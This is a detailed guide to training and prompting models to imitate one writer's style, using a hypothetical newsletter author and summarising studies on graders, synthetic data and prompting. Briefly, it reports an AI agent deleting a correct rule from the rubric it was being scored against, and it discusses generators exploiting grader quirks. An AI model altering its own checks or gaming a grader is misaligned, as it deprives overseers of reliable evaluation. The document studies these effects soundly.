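The place Pellow marks is probably more reliable than the name she gives the fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much three writers' selections overlapped when the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.57 for the words alone and 0.23 when the fault category also had to match. Two writers picked out the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and shortened it, while the other called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Both were right, so Pellow should save the exact words she changed as well as her reason.

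### Anti-examples

Pellow also has years of finished newsletters, which she can turn into pairs using Branwen's "anti-examples", without editing a model's draft. If she asks a chatbot to improve her sentences about the roofer, it might return "The roofer originally estimated two days, but weeks later he's practically part of the family, complete with his own mug!" She then uses the chatbot's version as the draft and her own as the correction.

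The model really has the faults shown in these pairs, and Pellow was happy to publish the corrected versions. But the pairs are rarely near misses, as the three in Branwen's *Manual of Style* show. In one, the correction replaces the chatbot's opening, "It is pivotal to recognize that mathematics can be conceptualized as", with "Mathematics resembles". That change teaches a clear lesson, but the corrected version also adds a comparison with speedrunning (finishing a video game as fast as possible) that wasn't in the chatbot's version. A model could learn from this that good editing includes adding new arguments.

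Another corrected version contains the phrase "why do we have odd this fascination", with two words in the wrong order. A model that imitates the correction may also copy the error. Pellow should proofread her side of each pair and check that both sides contain the same facts.

Asking the chatbot for a lighter edit may not bring the versions close enough, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models rewrite heavily even when told to make minimal changes. Pellow can instead keep one of the chatbot's changes, such as "practically part of the family", and undo the rest. This is slow by hand, but a model can make such near misses in bulk if someone checks them.

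Branwen reports a related trick in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*. During work on a very short story by Robin Sloan, the model's suggestions improved when Branwen negated them, especially when the model first had to consider why its earlier suggestions were bad. Branwen thinks models treat corrections superficially unless they are made to reason about them. This anecdote covers only one story, but it fits the gain that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured when they added reasons.

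### What a single sentence leaves out

Judging sentences one at a time can miss repetition. "He has his own mug now" is a good sentence the first time a newsletter makes that joke. If the plumber has a favourite chair in the next paragraph and the plasterer gets a birthday card in the one after, the newsletter has told the same joke three times, even though each sentence passes on its own. Chakrabarty and colleagues had their writers edit paragraphs partly because a paragraph shows style and context better than a sentence does.

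Rhythm is harder still, since much of it exists only across sentences. Consider this passage:

"The roofer came on Monday. The rain came on Tuesday. The roofer left on Tuesday. The bucket stayed until March."

Each sentence has five words and follows all of Pellow's rules, but together they sound like a telegram. She would prefer this:

"The roofer came on Monday. The rain came on Tuesday and the roofer went with it. The bucket stayed until March."

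The sentences now have 5, 11 and 5 words. No label on any one of the original four sentences could have recorded the fault, so Pellow should read each candidate with the sentences around it and grade some whole paragraphs separately.

Pellow's standards may also drift during a session. After forty chatbot sentences about gutters, a merely plain one can look good. By the evening, she may be rejecting sentences just because they repeat a familiar detail, such as a mug. The professional writers found model text so repetitive that editing it made them feel robotic. Pellow can work in short sessions and shuffle the candidates so any drift doesn't fall on a single topic. She can also start each session by rereading ten sentences whose labels she has already settled.

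### Measuring the writer's consistency

Pellow can check how consistent she is by grading some sentences twice. She picks 50 at random from the 300 she has labelled, waits a couple of weeks, hides the old labels, shuffles the sentences and grades them again.

Suppose that she originally labelled 30 of them good and 20 nearly good. The second time, she again calls 25 of the 30 good and 16 of the 20 nearly good. Her two sets of labels agree on 41 of 50 sentences, or 82%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. She used "good" for 60% of the sentences the first time and 58% the second, so unrelated labels with those frequencies would agree on this proportion:

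$$p_e = 0.60 \times 0.58 + 0.40 \times 0.42 = 0.516$$

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.516}{1 - 0.516} \approx 0.63$$

With only 50 sentences the estimate is rough, and her true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

Of the nine sentences whose grades changed, five went down and four went up, which looks like ordinary wavering. If all nine had gone down, that would probably mean her standard had risen, and she would need to regrade the older sentences.

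Judgments of near misses will waver somewhat, because sentences that differ only slightly are the hardest to tell apart. When the trained judge of Chakrabarty and colleagues scored two texts within half a point of each other, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. Pellow's own edits partly avoid this difficulty, since she knows which version she meant to be better. Pairs this close can also cause problems in DPO training.

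She should reread the nine sentences whose labels changed. If she can say why one is only nearly good, she keeps it and writes down the reason. Otherwise, she is better off dropping it.

The 82% also limits what she can expect from a grader. Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of differing from her settled opinion, independently in the two rounds. The labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

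$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.10$$

On these assumptions, about 30 of her 300 labels are wrong by her own standards. A grader that matched her settled opinion perfectly would agree with only 90% of the labels, so a grader that scores 97% on the sentences it learned from has probably memorised some of her mistakes.

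## How can a small set be expanded with generated examples, and who checks them?

Pellow's 300 labelled sentences are few for training; two training projects described below used 1,242 and about 17,200 pairs of texts. A model can generate the additional examples in an afternoon. Checking them is harder, because the obvious checker is another model, and models tend to rate prose written by models highly.

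### New sentences from the document and examples

The simplest way to get more sentences is to give a model the style constitution, ten good sentences and a subject, and ask for twenty more. The most likely failure is that the model copies an example and changes the nouns, as in "The gutter came down on Thursday. A man came on Monday and confirmed it." A grader familiar with Pellow's work will pass this because it is almost identical to what she wrote.

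She will get more variety if each request includes a different ten of her good sentences and an incident from her notes, rather than one the model invents. Using her notes also helps the examples follow her rule of stating as fact only what the notes record. A model trained on hundreds of invented incidents may learn that it is allowed to invent them.

She can also add the style afterwards. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which deals with generated dialogues, describes both putting the user's writing style in the prompt and rewriting the text after it is generated. One of its rewriters is trained to make model text sound human in general, which limits the range of styles it can produce. Another version also gets examples of the particular user's writing. Pellow would need the examples, because text can sound human without sounding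 like her.

### Small edits

A model can also add a chosen fault to a good sentence. Pellow gives it "The roofer said two days. He has his own mug now" and asks for the same text with the joke explained and nothing else changed. Because she chose the fault, she already knows how to label the result and why it is worse. A short program can compare the two versions word by word and discard any pair where the model changed more than one stretch of text.

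A minimal edit makes a bad example only if it breaks something, though. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used minimal edits to make extra *good* examples for training a reward model, a grader whose scores can steer another model's training. Theirs scores how closely a text matches a sample of someone's writing. They had a large model replace five or six words of a real paragraph with close synonyms, leaving the nouns and word order alone, and labelled the result as matching the author. Their bad examples were other people's writing, deliberately random continuations, and the large model's attempts to imitate the author. GPT-4o then scored samples of each for similarity to the author's writing, from 0 to 10.

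| Text | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Other writing by the same author | Good | 9.41 |
| Real text with five or six synonyms swapped | Good | 9.39 |
| A model's imitation of the author | Bad | 5.89 |
| Writing by other authors | Bad | 3.86 |
| A continuation in a random style | Bad | 2.41 |

GPT-4o barely distinguished the author's real work from the version with swapped words. Pellow would notice a synonym swap like "The boiler ceased on Tuesday" because she would never write it. Such swaps are an easy way to generate candidates, but she has to label them herself.

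The imitations may be more useful to her because they contain the faults a model actually makes when it imitates someone. TICL, a prompting method, also uses the model's own attempts as bad examples.

Li and colleagues also had the large model compare each good text with its bad partner and explain which was closer to the author. They dropped any explanation that contradicted the label, and kept about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors. After training on these, a 7-billion-parameter grader chose correctly about 94% of the time on authors it hadn't seen, up from about 77% before training. But dropping the contradictions probably removed hard pairs along with mislabelled ones. And if the test pairs were made the same way, many of them compared an author with a different writer, which is easier than telling Pellow's writing from a near miss.

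Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, made even smaller edits. When a model writes a banned phrase, their program goes back to the phrase's first token, marks it as rejected, and marks plausible alternatives as preferred. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". One small model used the name Elara about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. These pairs are near misses in Winston's sense and require no human labour. They cover only faults that a program can recognise, so they would miss a fault such as explaining a joke.

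### Paraphrases of the writer's own paragraphs

A machine can also paraphrase Pellow's real paragraphs in bulk, and each paraphrase can then be presented as the draft and the original as the revision. Branwen does the same with a chatbot's edits. Chakravorty built a system of this kind, InMyStyle, and tested it on one author's scientific papers (*Small Is Enough*, 2026).

Chakravorty extracted 487 paragraphs from about 36 papers. Three small models from different families each paraphrased every paragraph, giving 1,461 pairs. Using three models reduced the risk that the system would learn to undo the habits of only one. A program then made about half of the paraphrases worse by changing "use" to "utilize" or adding stock framing phrases. It also dropped words from about 30% of them or added small typing errors.

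Chakravorty trained LoRA adapters on four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to turn each paraphrase back into the original. Each adapter was small, with a rank of 8. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, a rank-8 adapter adds 16,000 numbers to the original million. The models were trained to predict only the author's words, not the paraphrases. Training made three passes through the data and took under 10 minutes for the smallest model and 68 for the largest, on one laptop.

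Chakravorty held back 73 of the paragraphs, with their 219 paraphrases, and scored the rewrites of those with a weighted sum:

$$Q = 0.40A + 0.25C + 0.15T + 0.15\tilde{R} + 0.05\tilde{S}$$

$A$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the author, rather than one of the paraphrasing models, wrote the text. $C$ is similarity in meaning to the paraphrase, and $T$ is similarity to the original paragraph. $\tilde{R}$ measures the removal of listed chatbot words, and $\tilde{S}$ measures movement towards the author's averages for features such as sentence length. All four models scored between 0.689 and 0.695 with either of two methods for choosing tokens, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

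The scoring is lenient. Even without counting $A$ or $T$, a program that returned the paraphrase unchanged would get full marks for $C$ and half marks for $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{S}$. That adds up to 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.35, half of what the trained models got.

The voice measures are less encouraging. $A$ stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. The style averages hardly moved either, although Chakravorty explains that paragraph length outweighed the other features in that measure. The clearest gain was that the text sounded less like a chatbot. Five chatbots rated how AI-generated each text seemed, from 0 to 10, and gave the human originals 3.47 on average, the rewrites 5.34 and the paraphrases 6.85. Chakravorty concludes that the system makes text more natural but does much less to recover a personal style.

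The study had no human raters and no comparison with an untrained model or a plain prompt, so some of the gain may not come from the training. A personal voice is also hard to find in scientific papers, because co-authors and reviewers shape the text. A newsletter written by one person would suit the method better. But the method trains a model to rewrite drafts, so Pellow would still need something else to turn her notes into a draft.

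### What a filter does to the mixture

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates, and Pellow would call 30% of them good. A grader passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. It therefore accepts 270 good sentences and 140 others, and the share of good ones in the accepted set is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

So a third of the "good" set is still bad. Changing one assumption at a time shows where to spend effort.

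| Assumption changed | Accepted | Share good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 66% |
| The grader passes every good sentence | 440 | 68% |
| The grader passes only 5% of the rest | 305 | 89% |
| Only 10% of the candidates are good | 270 | 33% |
| The grader passes 40% of the good ones and 60% of the rest | 540 | 22% |

Pellow should make the grader strict, because candidates are easy to generate and rejecting bad sentences matters far more than catching every good one. Better candidates help too. In the last row, the filter leaves her worse off than the 30% she started with.

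She can estimate both pass rates by running the grader on held-out sentences she has labelled. Inconsistency in her own labels makes the estimates slightly less accurate. If 10% of her labels are wrong, a set that is really 66% good will look about 63% good when she checks it.

Adding another grader with the same pass rates would raise the share of good sentences to about 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, but two language models' mistakes probably aren't independent.

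### Model graders and their taste

*On Slop*, a 2026 essay on the blog Universal Prior, describes a grader like the one in the last row. The author, who drafts posts with Claude, reduced a paragraph to a list of points and had a model write five new versions from it. A model grader chose as the best a version that opened with "Here's the puzzle" and ended with "And yet there he is". The author thought it was worse than the original. In a larger blind comparison between human text and model rewrites, the author preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model judge preferred it in 5%.

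Reversing a judge's rankings isn't a reliable way to find the best draft. The draft it ranks last might sound the least like a chatbot, but it might also be incoherent.

Larger studies agree with the blogger's judgment, which is weak evidence on its own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) had people rate 100 human stories and 100 by recent models without knowing which was which. They found no clear difference on nine of 11 qualities and preferred the models' stories on the other two. A model judge scored the models' stories higher on all 11 and gave every one of them full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores couldn't be used to filter them. The study tested only one model judge, which was open-source.

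A judge model from a different company may still favour model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, and the data suggest that an extra preference above about four percentage points is unlikely. Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying data are public.

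Model judges can still favour their own writing when they check rules. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions with objective answers, such as whether a text contained commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing text if they had written it. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias was stronger when judges chose between two texts than when they answered yes-or-no questions.

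*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that model judges preferred generated summaries to human ones, and that the preference grew as the wording of the two diverged. If that holds outside summaries, a general judge will rate Pellow's writing lower the more it sounds like her.

Some precautions are cheap:

- Pellow should show each pair in both orders. In a typical run of the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, order alone decided about 40% of the choices.
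- She should hide where each text came from. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges raised the scores of items labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, whatever the true source.
- She should use a different model for grading than for writing.

Before any of this, she can give the judge 40 of her own paragraphs, each paired with a chatbot's paraphrase, and count how often it picks hers. If it picks the paraphrases more often, shuffling won't correct that.

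Training a grader on expert edits helps somewhat. The best grader that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained this way agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons of general writing quality. A grader trained on one person's edits might do better or worse.

### Rules and narrow critics

*On Slop* replaces the single judge with a program that counts items from a fixed list of chatbot words and patterns, and a panel of model critics that each look for only one kind of faulty thinking. When a critic flags a sentence, the writing model gets the details and tries again. The program rejects any edit that raises the count, and the critics narrow their focus as the draft improves. After six rounds, the count was usually at or near zero.

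The author tested the loop on 40 new paragraphs, blindly comparing its version of each with a single rewrite by a leading model and with the human original. The loop's version clearly beat the single rewrite and did about as well as the original. But with only 40 paragraphs, the author's true rate of preferring the loop's version to the original could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The author was also the only labeller and recognised some of the originals. The author found the loop's prose a bit flat, which is a poor result when the goal is to reproduce a voice. The month's experiments cost about $300 in model fees.

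Pellow can adapt the critics to her own rules. One would check only whether the text comments on a mishap after describing it, and another would compare each stated fact with her notes.

Rule-based checkers are fast, give the same answer every time and have no taste of their own. Tramel (2026), in *Slop Guard*, describes building one. The first version deducted points for about 80 words and 50 phrases, and gave a perfect 100 to a blog post written with an AI agent. A reader then noticed that the post kept using phrases like "keywords, not questions". Any one of these was fine, so the new version penalises repetition. For some patterns, it multiplies the penalty by

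$$m = 1 + 2.5(n-1)$$

where $n$ counts the uses so far. The third use costs six times as much as the first.

Tramel then tried the checker on seven pieces by well-known technical writers, all from before 2020. Five scored between 81 and 91 out of 100, and an unedited chatbot post scored 12. But a 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming scored 39, below the repetitive blog post at 45. Tramel attributes the low score to the lecture's length and natural speech patterns. Pellow should test her checker on her back issues in the same way, and change the checker if they fail.

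The program also measures rhythm by dividing the standard deviation of sentence length by the mean. It flags a passage as monotonous if this ratio is below 0.3. Pellow's telegram about the roofer and the bucket, which has four sentences of five words each, has a ratio of 0. The version she preferred, with sentences of 5, 11 and 5 words, has a ratio of 0.40. The rule applies only to passages of five sentences or more, so she would have to lower that minimum to flag the telegram.

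A broken rule is easy to miss because it raises no alerts, and a working rule raises none on clean prose either. *Voices*, a set of writing styles turned into rules for the prose checker Vale, therefore tests its rules on paired texts. The rules run first on a faulty draft, and the program compares their alerts with a saved list. They then run on a clean rewrite, where they must raise no alerts. One of the styles bans all hedging, so Pellow would have to turn that rule off to keep "probably".

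### Writing to please the grader

Rewriting text until it reaches a target score will exploit whatever the grader overlooks. Steve Krouse, the founder of the coding site Val Town, had an AI agent build a rubric that could distinguish his posts from other people's, then redraft new posts until they scored above 90. He reports in *steve-eval* that the results "weren't great" and that whole sections needed rewriting by hand.

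The agent also deleted a correct rule from the rubric. Krouse never types em dashes and had added a rule saying so, but the agent found an em dash in a post that a colleague had ghost-written under Krouse's name. Pellow should check her reference set for guest pieces and anything an editor has revised.

Tramel suggests using the checker's score as part of the reward in training, but concedes that a model trained on that score alone would learn to write very short texts. A text that says only "The boiler stopped" would break none of the rules. A model could also replace a listed pattern with an unlisted one, writing "less a repair than a rescue" when the checker searches for "not a repair".

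Keeping one grader out of the loop can show whether the generator is exploiting the other graders' quirks instead of writing better sentences. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write test problems meant to be hard for two particular models. The agent might have found quirks of those two models instead of real difficulty, so the researchers also ran a third model and never showed the agent its scores. Pellow can likewise hide one judge's scores from the generator, and read and score a random 50 of the accepted sentences herself after each round. If the loop's score rises while hers doesn't, she should stop and go back to an earlier version.

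### Keeping variety, and keeping the test clean

Even a filter that works as intended makes the set less varied. The model mostly writes likely sentences and the grader passes familiar ones, so after a few rounds all the examples can sound alike. Tutone and colleagues warn that models may drift towards uniform prose when they prepare, judge and learn from each other's text without human supervision.

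Pellow can replace days, names and numbers with blanks and discard sentences that then look nearly alike, such as a repeat of the gutter sentence with only the day changed to Thursday. She can also cap the number of sentences that use the same joke and compare the spread of sentence lengths with that in her back issues. All of her own sentences should stay in the final set, however many generated ones she adds. Using several generator models gives more variety than using one, but any of them may pass on more than prose habits. Models can pick up traits from another model's text even when the text shows no sign of those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

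Expansion also makes it easy to leak test answers into the training data. InMyStyle has three paraphrases of every paragraph, all with the same original as the answer. If Chakravorty had assigned each paraphrase at random, with a 15% chance of going into the test set, about 98% of test paraphrases (1 − 0.15²) would have had at least one of the other two in the training data, so the model would already have trained on the answer. Chakravorty instead split the paragraphs first, so all paraphrases of a paragraph went into the same set.

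Before she generates anything, Pellow should set aside ten whole newsletters, excluding the one with the boiler in it. She should keep these ten, and any edits or paraphrases of them, out of the prompts, the grader's examples and the counts behind her rules.

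## How far do the document and examples get when they are only put in the prompt?

Pellow now has a style constitution, 300 graded sentences and a larger set of generated ones, and the easiest way to use them is to put some of them in a prompt. Published tests suggest that this moves a model noticeably towards a writer's style, but that most of the change comes from whole samples of the writing and the constitution helps less than one might expect.

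The result also depends on the kind of writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), three models wrote from five examples of an ordinary author's work. An authorship checker matched the output to the author about 96% of the time for news and 95% for emails, but 68% for Reddit posts and 19% for blogs. Some of that gap may come from the checker, but the blog result is more relevant to Pellow's newsletter, which is closer to a blog than to a news report.

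### Writing the style down first

Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, tested whether a model imitates someone better if it describes their style first. Their framework, StylePrism, lists 28 aspects of style in seven groups, from word choice and syntax to tone and layout. Their method, SP-Refine, uses the list in four calls to a model:

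1. The model reads four samples by the author and fills in all 28 aspects. For each one it describes a pattern and quotes phrases as evidence, and for 22 of them it also notes what the author avoids. Where it sees no pattern, it has to say so.
2. It drafts the new text from the samples, without seeing the profile.
3. It revises the draft to fit the profile and the samples, then scores the result from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting.
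4. It revises again, starting with the lowest scores and leaving alone anything that scored 4 or 5.

The test covered 8,834 paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, with three fast, cheap models from different companies. The baseline, plain retrieval, put the four past texts closest in topic into the prompt and added an instruction like "Following the given patterns". Three scores measured how much wording the output shared with what the author had actually written. SP-Refine beat plain retrieval in 25 of 27 comparisons (three tasks, three models and three scores), by 10.2% on average. Individual results ranged from 5.4% worse to 35.8% better.

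Patel and colleagues then had the model write from the profile without the samples, and it did worse than with the full method in all 27 comparisons. According to a model judge, the main loss was in vocabulary, while formatting often improved. A description can apparently convey a rule like "no bullet points" but not which words a person tends to use. Pellow refined her constitution over weeks, so it may be better than a profile that a model wrote in one attempt from four samples, but she should still send some of her back issues with it.

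The profile matters less than the main result suggests. Patel and colleagues also tested the drafting step alone. In this single call, the model silently studies the samples, writes a draft, and checks it against them. With two of the models, the full method scored higher than the drafting step alone in 13 of 18 comparisons, but by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. With DeepSeek's model, the extra steps lowered the score in eight of nine comparisons. So most of the gain over plain retrieval came from the drafting step, which asks the model to study the samples.

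Overlap scores are also an indirect measure of style. The simplest of the three, ROUGE-1, is usually

$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where $m$ is the number of words the two texts share, and $c$ and $r$ are their lengths. Take Pellow's boiler passage, which has 13 words, as the real text. The version that adds "which tells you something about plumbers" has 19 words and shares all 13, so it scores 26/32, or 0.81. "The boiler died on Tuesday. By Friday a man had come to agree" is much closer to her voice, but it shares only seven words and scores 0.54.

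The model judge scored style separately and rated SP-Refine above plain retrieval in eight of nine settings, by an average of 0.21 points out of 5. But the reviews scored only 2.2 to 2.7 for style, where 3 means adequate. The judge was also one of the three writing models, and because it compared each output with the real text, it may have rewarded similar content as well as style. No people rated the outputs.

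Whether samples on a similar topic help depends on how the result is measured. They beat random samples by the same author in all 27 of Patel and colleagues' comparisons, but *Catch Me If You Can?* found that they reduced the authorship match for emails from 95% to 81%. Samples about boilers supply words about boilers, which raises word overlap without necessarily conveying a voice. Pellow should pick samples that show different habits, even if some are about slates rather than boilers.

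Extracted profiles also need checking. Patel and colleagues publish one in full, and it lists the markers they placed between samples as part of the author's formatting. The model also miscounted the words in both sentences it quoted as evidence of sentence length. Much of the profile was still right. For example, it predicted 24 words per sentence, and the author's next abstract averaged 25.5.

Even a correct profile won't fit everything the author writes. The same profile includes a rule against the first person, but the author's next abstract contains "we propose". Another profile listed fractional star ratings as a reviewer's fingerprint, but the reviewer left one out. A model that applied Pellow's rules strictly would follow them more consistently than she does.

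### Learning from failed attempts

TICL, short for Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning, builds a prompt out of the model's own mistakes. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, start with a handful of tasks and the texts a person wrote for them. For Pellow, one round might go like this:

1. The program hides her passage about the roofer, shows the model her other samples and asks it to write about the roofer.
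2. The model writes: "The roofer promised two days, but three weeks later he's honestly part of the family."
3. A second call compares this with her passage and explains the difference: the attempt uses a general phrase where she has the mug, and it runs her two sentences together.
4. If the model decides that the attempt already matches her style, the program discards it. Otherwise it adds the attempt and the explanation to the prompt, beneath her own passage.

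The program goes through all the samples four times. At intervals it tests the growing prompt on texts it has held back, and it keeps the version that did best. Each sample ends up as a task $x$, the writer's text $y$ and a set of failed attempts $\tilde{y}$ with explanations $e$:

$$\big(x,\; y,\; \{(\tilde{y}_1, e_1), (\tilde{y}_2, e_2), \dots\}\big)$$

Cho and colleagues tested this on ten students' emails and essays and ten journalists' news articles. They used 12 texts per person: seven to build the prompt, two to choose the best version and three for the test. GPT-4o then judged whether a model's text or the author's real one was closer in style to five other samples. A win rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

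| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Automatically refined instruction, no examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples | 21.0% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Examples and a written style guide | 12.0% | 21.5% | 44.0% | 51.0% |
| TICL | 31.0% | 28.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

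The refined instructions seemed sensible, advising simple sentence structures for example, but they never produced the best results. That agrees with what Patel and colleagues found when they removed the samples. Adding a style guide to the examples didn't reliably help either.

TICL also beat DITTO, a method that fine-tunes a model on the author's texts, in 76.6% of comparisons on average and 91.5% at best. But DITTO used a model with 7 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the two prompted models, so the result is weak evidence on whether fine-tuning captures a voice better than prompting does. Reader studies test that more directly.

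The explanations mattered most. Without them, TICL lost about three quarters of its advantage over plain examples with both models, so Pellow has good reason to keep writing down why a sentence is only nearly good. The explanations worked about equally well whichever model wrote them, but the finished prompts didn't transfer between models. With the prompt built for Claude, GPT-4o won 18.3% of the time, less than with plain examples. A model seems to learn best from its own mistakes, so Pellow should collect failed attempts from the model she plans to use. The method backfired with GPT-4o mini and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which kept writing in the style of the bad examples.

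The judge's verdicts need some caution:

- Cho and colleagues kept the 20 authors whose style the judge recognised most reliably. It identified those authors about 97% of the time, against roughly 90% for all the students and 80% for all the journalists in the stricter test. Writers with a less distinctive voice may gain less.
- A model judge also chose which version of the TICL prompt to keep. Without that selection, GPT-4o's win rate on the students' texts fell from 31.0% to 22.5%, barely above plain examples. Claude's hardly changed.
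- People identified the right author 85.4% of the time in a similar test, but nobody asked them to compare TICL's output with the alternatives.

GPT-4o was also one of the writers, although it rated Claude's texts higher than its own.

In one published example, a student arguing about online privacy asks a blunt question and answers it "No." TICL's version includes the line "expecting privacy is a bit ironic, don't you think?" This is less formal than the usual chatbot essay, but it sounds like someone other than the student, a difference the judge may have missed.

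### Rules for drafting and rules for revising

*Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent*, a post by a novelist, describes days spent on a style guide that grew longer and more precise while the prose stayed the same. The model's replies accepted every rule, but the next scene it wrote broke them. Splitting the rules finally helped. The model now drafts from positive instructions, such as a vocabulary to use and a rhythm to follow, and a later pass removes whatever the prohibitions rule out. The novelist calls the difference "immediate" but gives no measurements.

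The post's explanation is that a model finds it hard to write and to watch for forbidden patterns at the same time. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, offers some support. Rana asked a small model for one-word answers and banned the obvious one, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban, the probability that the model uses it anyway is roughly

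$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word was unlikely to begin with and in 44% when it was very likely. A chatbot's stock phrases are by definition likely, so bans might fail where Pellow most needs them. However, a model writing a newsletter can avoid a banned phrase by ending the sentence, an option it doesn't have when it can give only one word.

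Models given more room do much better. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which the player describes a word without using five related ones. Without the ban in the prompt, at most 34% of the descriptions were valid. With it, one model reached 91.2% and the other 97.4%, though the second fell to 72.2% with its reasoning switched off. Word bans can therefore go in the drafting prompt, at least for a model that reasons first. Neither experiment tested a habit with no fixed wording, such as explaining a joke.

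The novelist may also have succeeded simply because splitting the rules left the model fewer to follow at once, which alone made a large difference in Eliav's tests. Pellow might do as well by splitting them at random.

TICL also complicates the advice, because it shows the model faulty writing while it drafts, and the drafts improve. But TICL pairs each fault with a better version and an explanation, which show the model what to do instead. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models writing code followed rules less often when the rules went against their usual approach, and it similarly suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". Pellow can rewrite "don't explain the joke" as "end the paragraph on the last thing that happened".

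A revision pass works only if something finds the faults. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), a model trained to draft, review and revise followed those steps in 92% of its responses. It missed most problems, though its corrections often worked when it detected one. So Pellow shouldn't rely on telling the model to "check your work". She can use her rule-based program and narrow critics to look for faults, then list them in the revision prompt.

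The revision should also be small. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) warns that regenerating a whole text often breaks rules that the earlier version followed. The repair prompt in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) lists the broken guidelines and asks for "only necessary changes". Pellow should still compare the two versions, because the novelist found that the model often responds to a correction by deleting the passage.

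SP-Refine comes closest to testing the split, because it leaves out what the author avoids during drafting and includes it during revision. The revisions added little, but Patel and colleagues didn't try giving the samples and the whole profile at once, so nobody has yet compared the two arrangements directly. Splitting the rules is a sensible default, though the evidence for it is mostly one novelist's experience.

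### Changing the choice of each word

Conditioning can also act on decoding, the choice of each token, most simply by blocking banned words. Candussio and colleagues set the probability of the forbidden words and related words to zero, which raised the smaller model's rate of valid descriptions from 91.2% to 98.5%. The larger model did worse with blocking than with a prompt, mainly because it gave away the word it was describing, which nobody had told it to avoid. Blocking will reliably keep "delve" out of Pellow's newsletter, but it has the usual limits of a word list.

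*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to imitate a whole style during decoding. The method estimates how fine-tuning on an author's text would change the model's next word, and makes that change without training anything.

The first step is to measure the model's errors on the author's text. Suppose the model gives the full stop after "confirmed it" a probability of 0.05. Pellow put a full stop there, so its error is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and every other token's error is minus its probability. Fine-tuning would use these errors to adjust the weights, which would also change how the model writes other sentences.

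Weightless Fine-Tuning estimates that knock-on effect directly. It runs the model ten times on both texts, randomly switching off parts of the network, with the same parts off for both texts in each run. If the full stop's score in the gutter sentence rises and falls with its score in the boiler sentence, a correction to one should carry over to the other. The change in the scores at position $t$ of the new text is

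$$\Delta z_t = \eta \sum_{s} M_{t \leftarrow s}\, r_s$$

where $r_s$ is the error at position $s$ of the author's text, $M_{t \leftarrow s}$ is the estimated link between the two positions, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities. If the correction adds 2 to the full stop's logit and leaves the others alone, its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

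The tests covered paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets, with 50 authors for each. On Qwen3-8B, the method's average ROUGE-1 score was 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.271 for five excerpts in a prompt. The three approaches ranked in the same order on a Llama model. Two people compared 50 pairs of outputs and preferred the method to fine-tuning in 31, which is too few to rule out the possibility that the two are equally good.

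When Zhang and colleagues tried up to 20 excerpts in the ordinary prompt, performance peaked at five. They suggest that more excerpts add little information about the style or make the prompt too long for the model to handle well. This result is for models with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may benefit from more excerpts. Weightless Fine-Tuning itself did improve with more text. Its average score was 0.288 with a quarter of the author's text, 0.309 with half and 0.335 with all of it.

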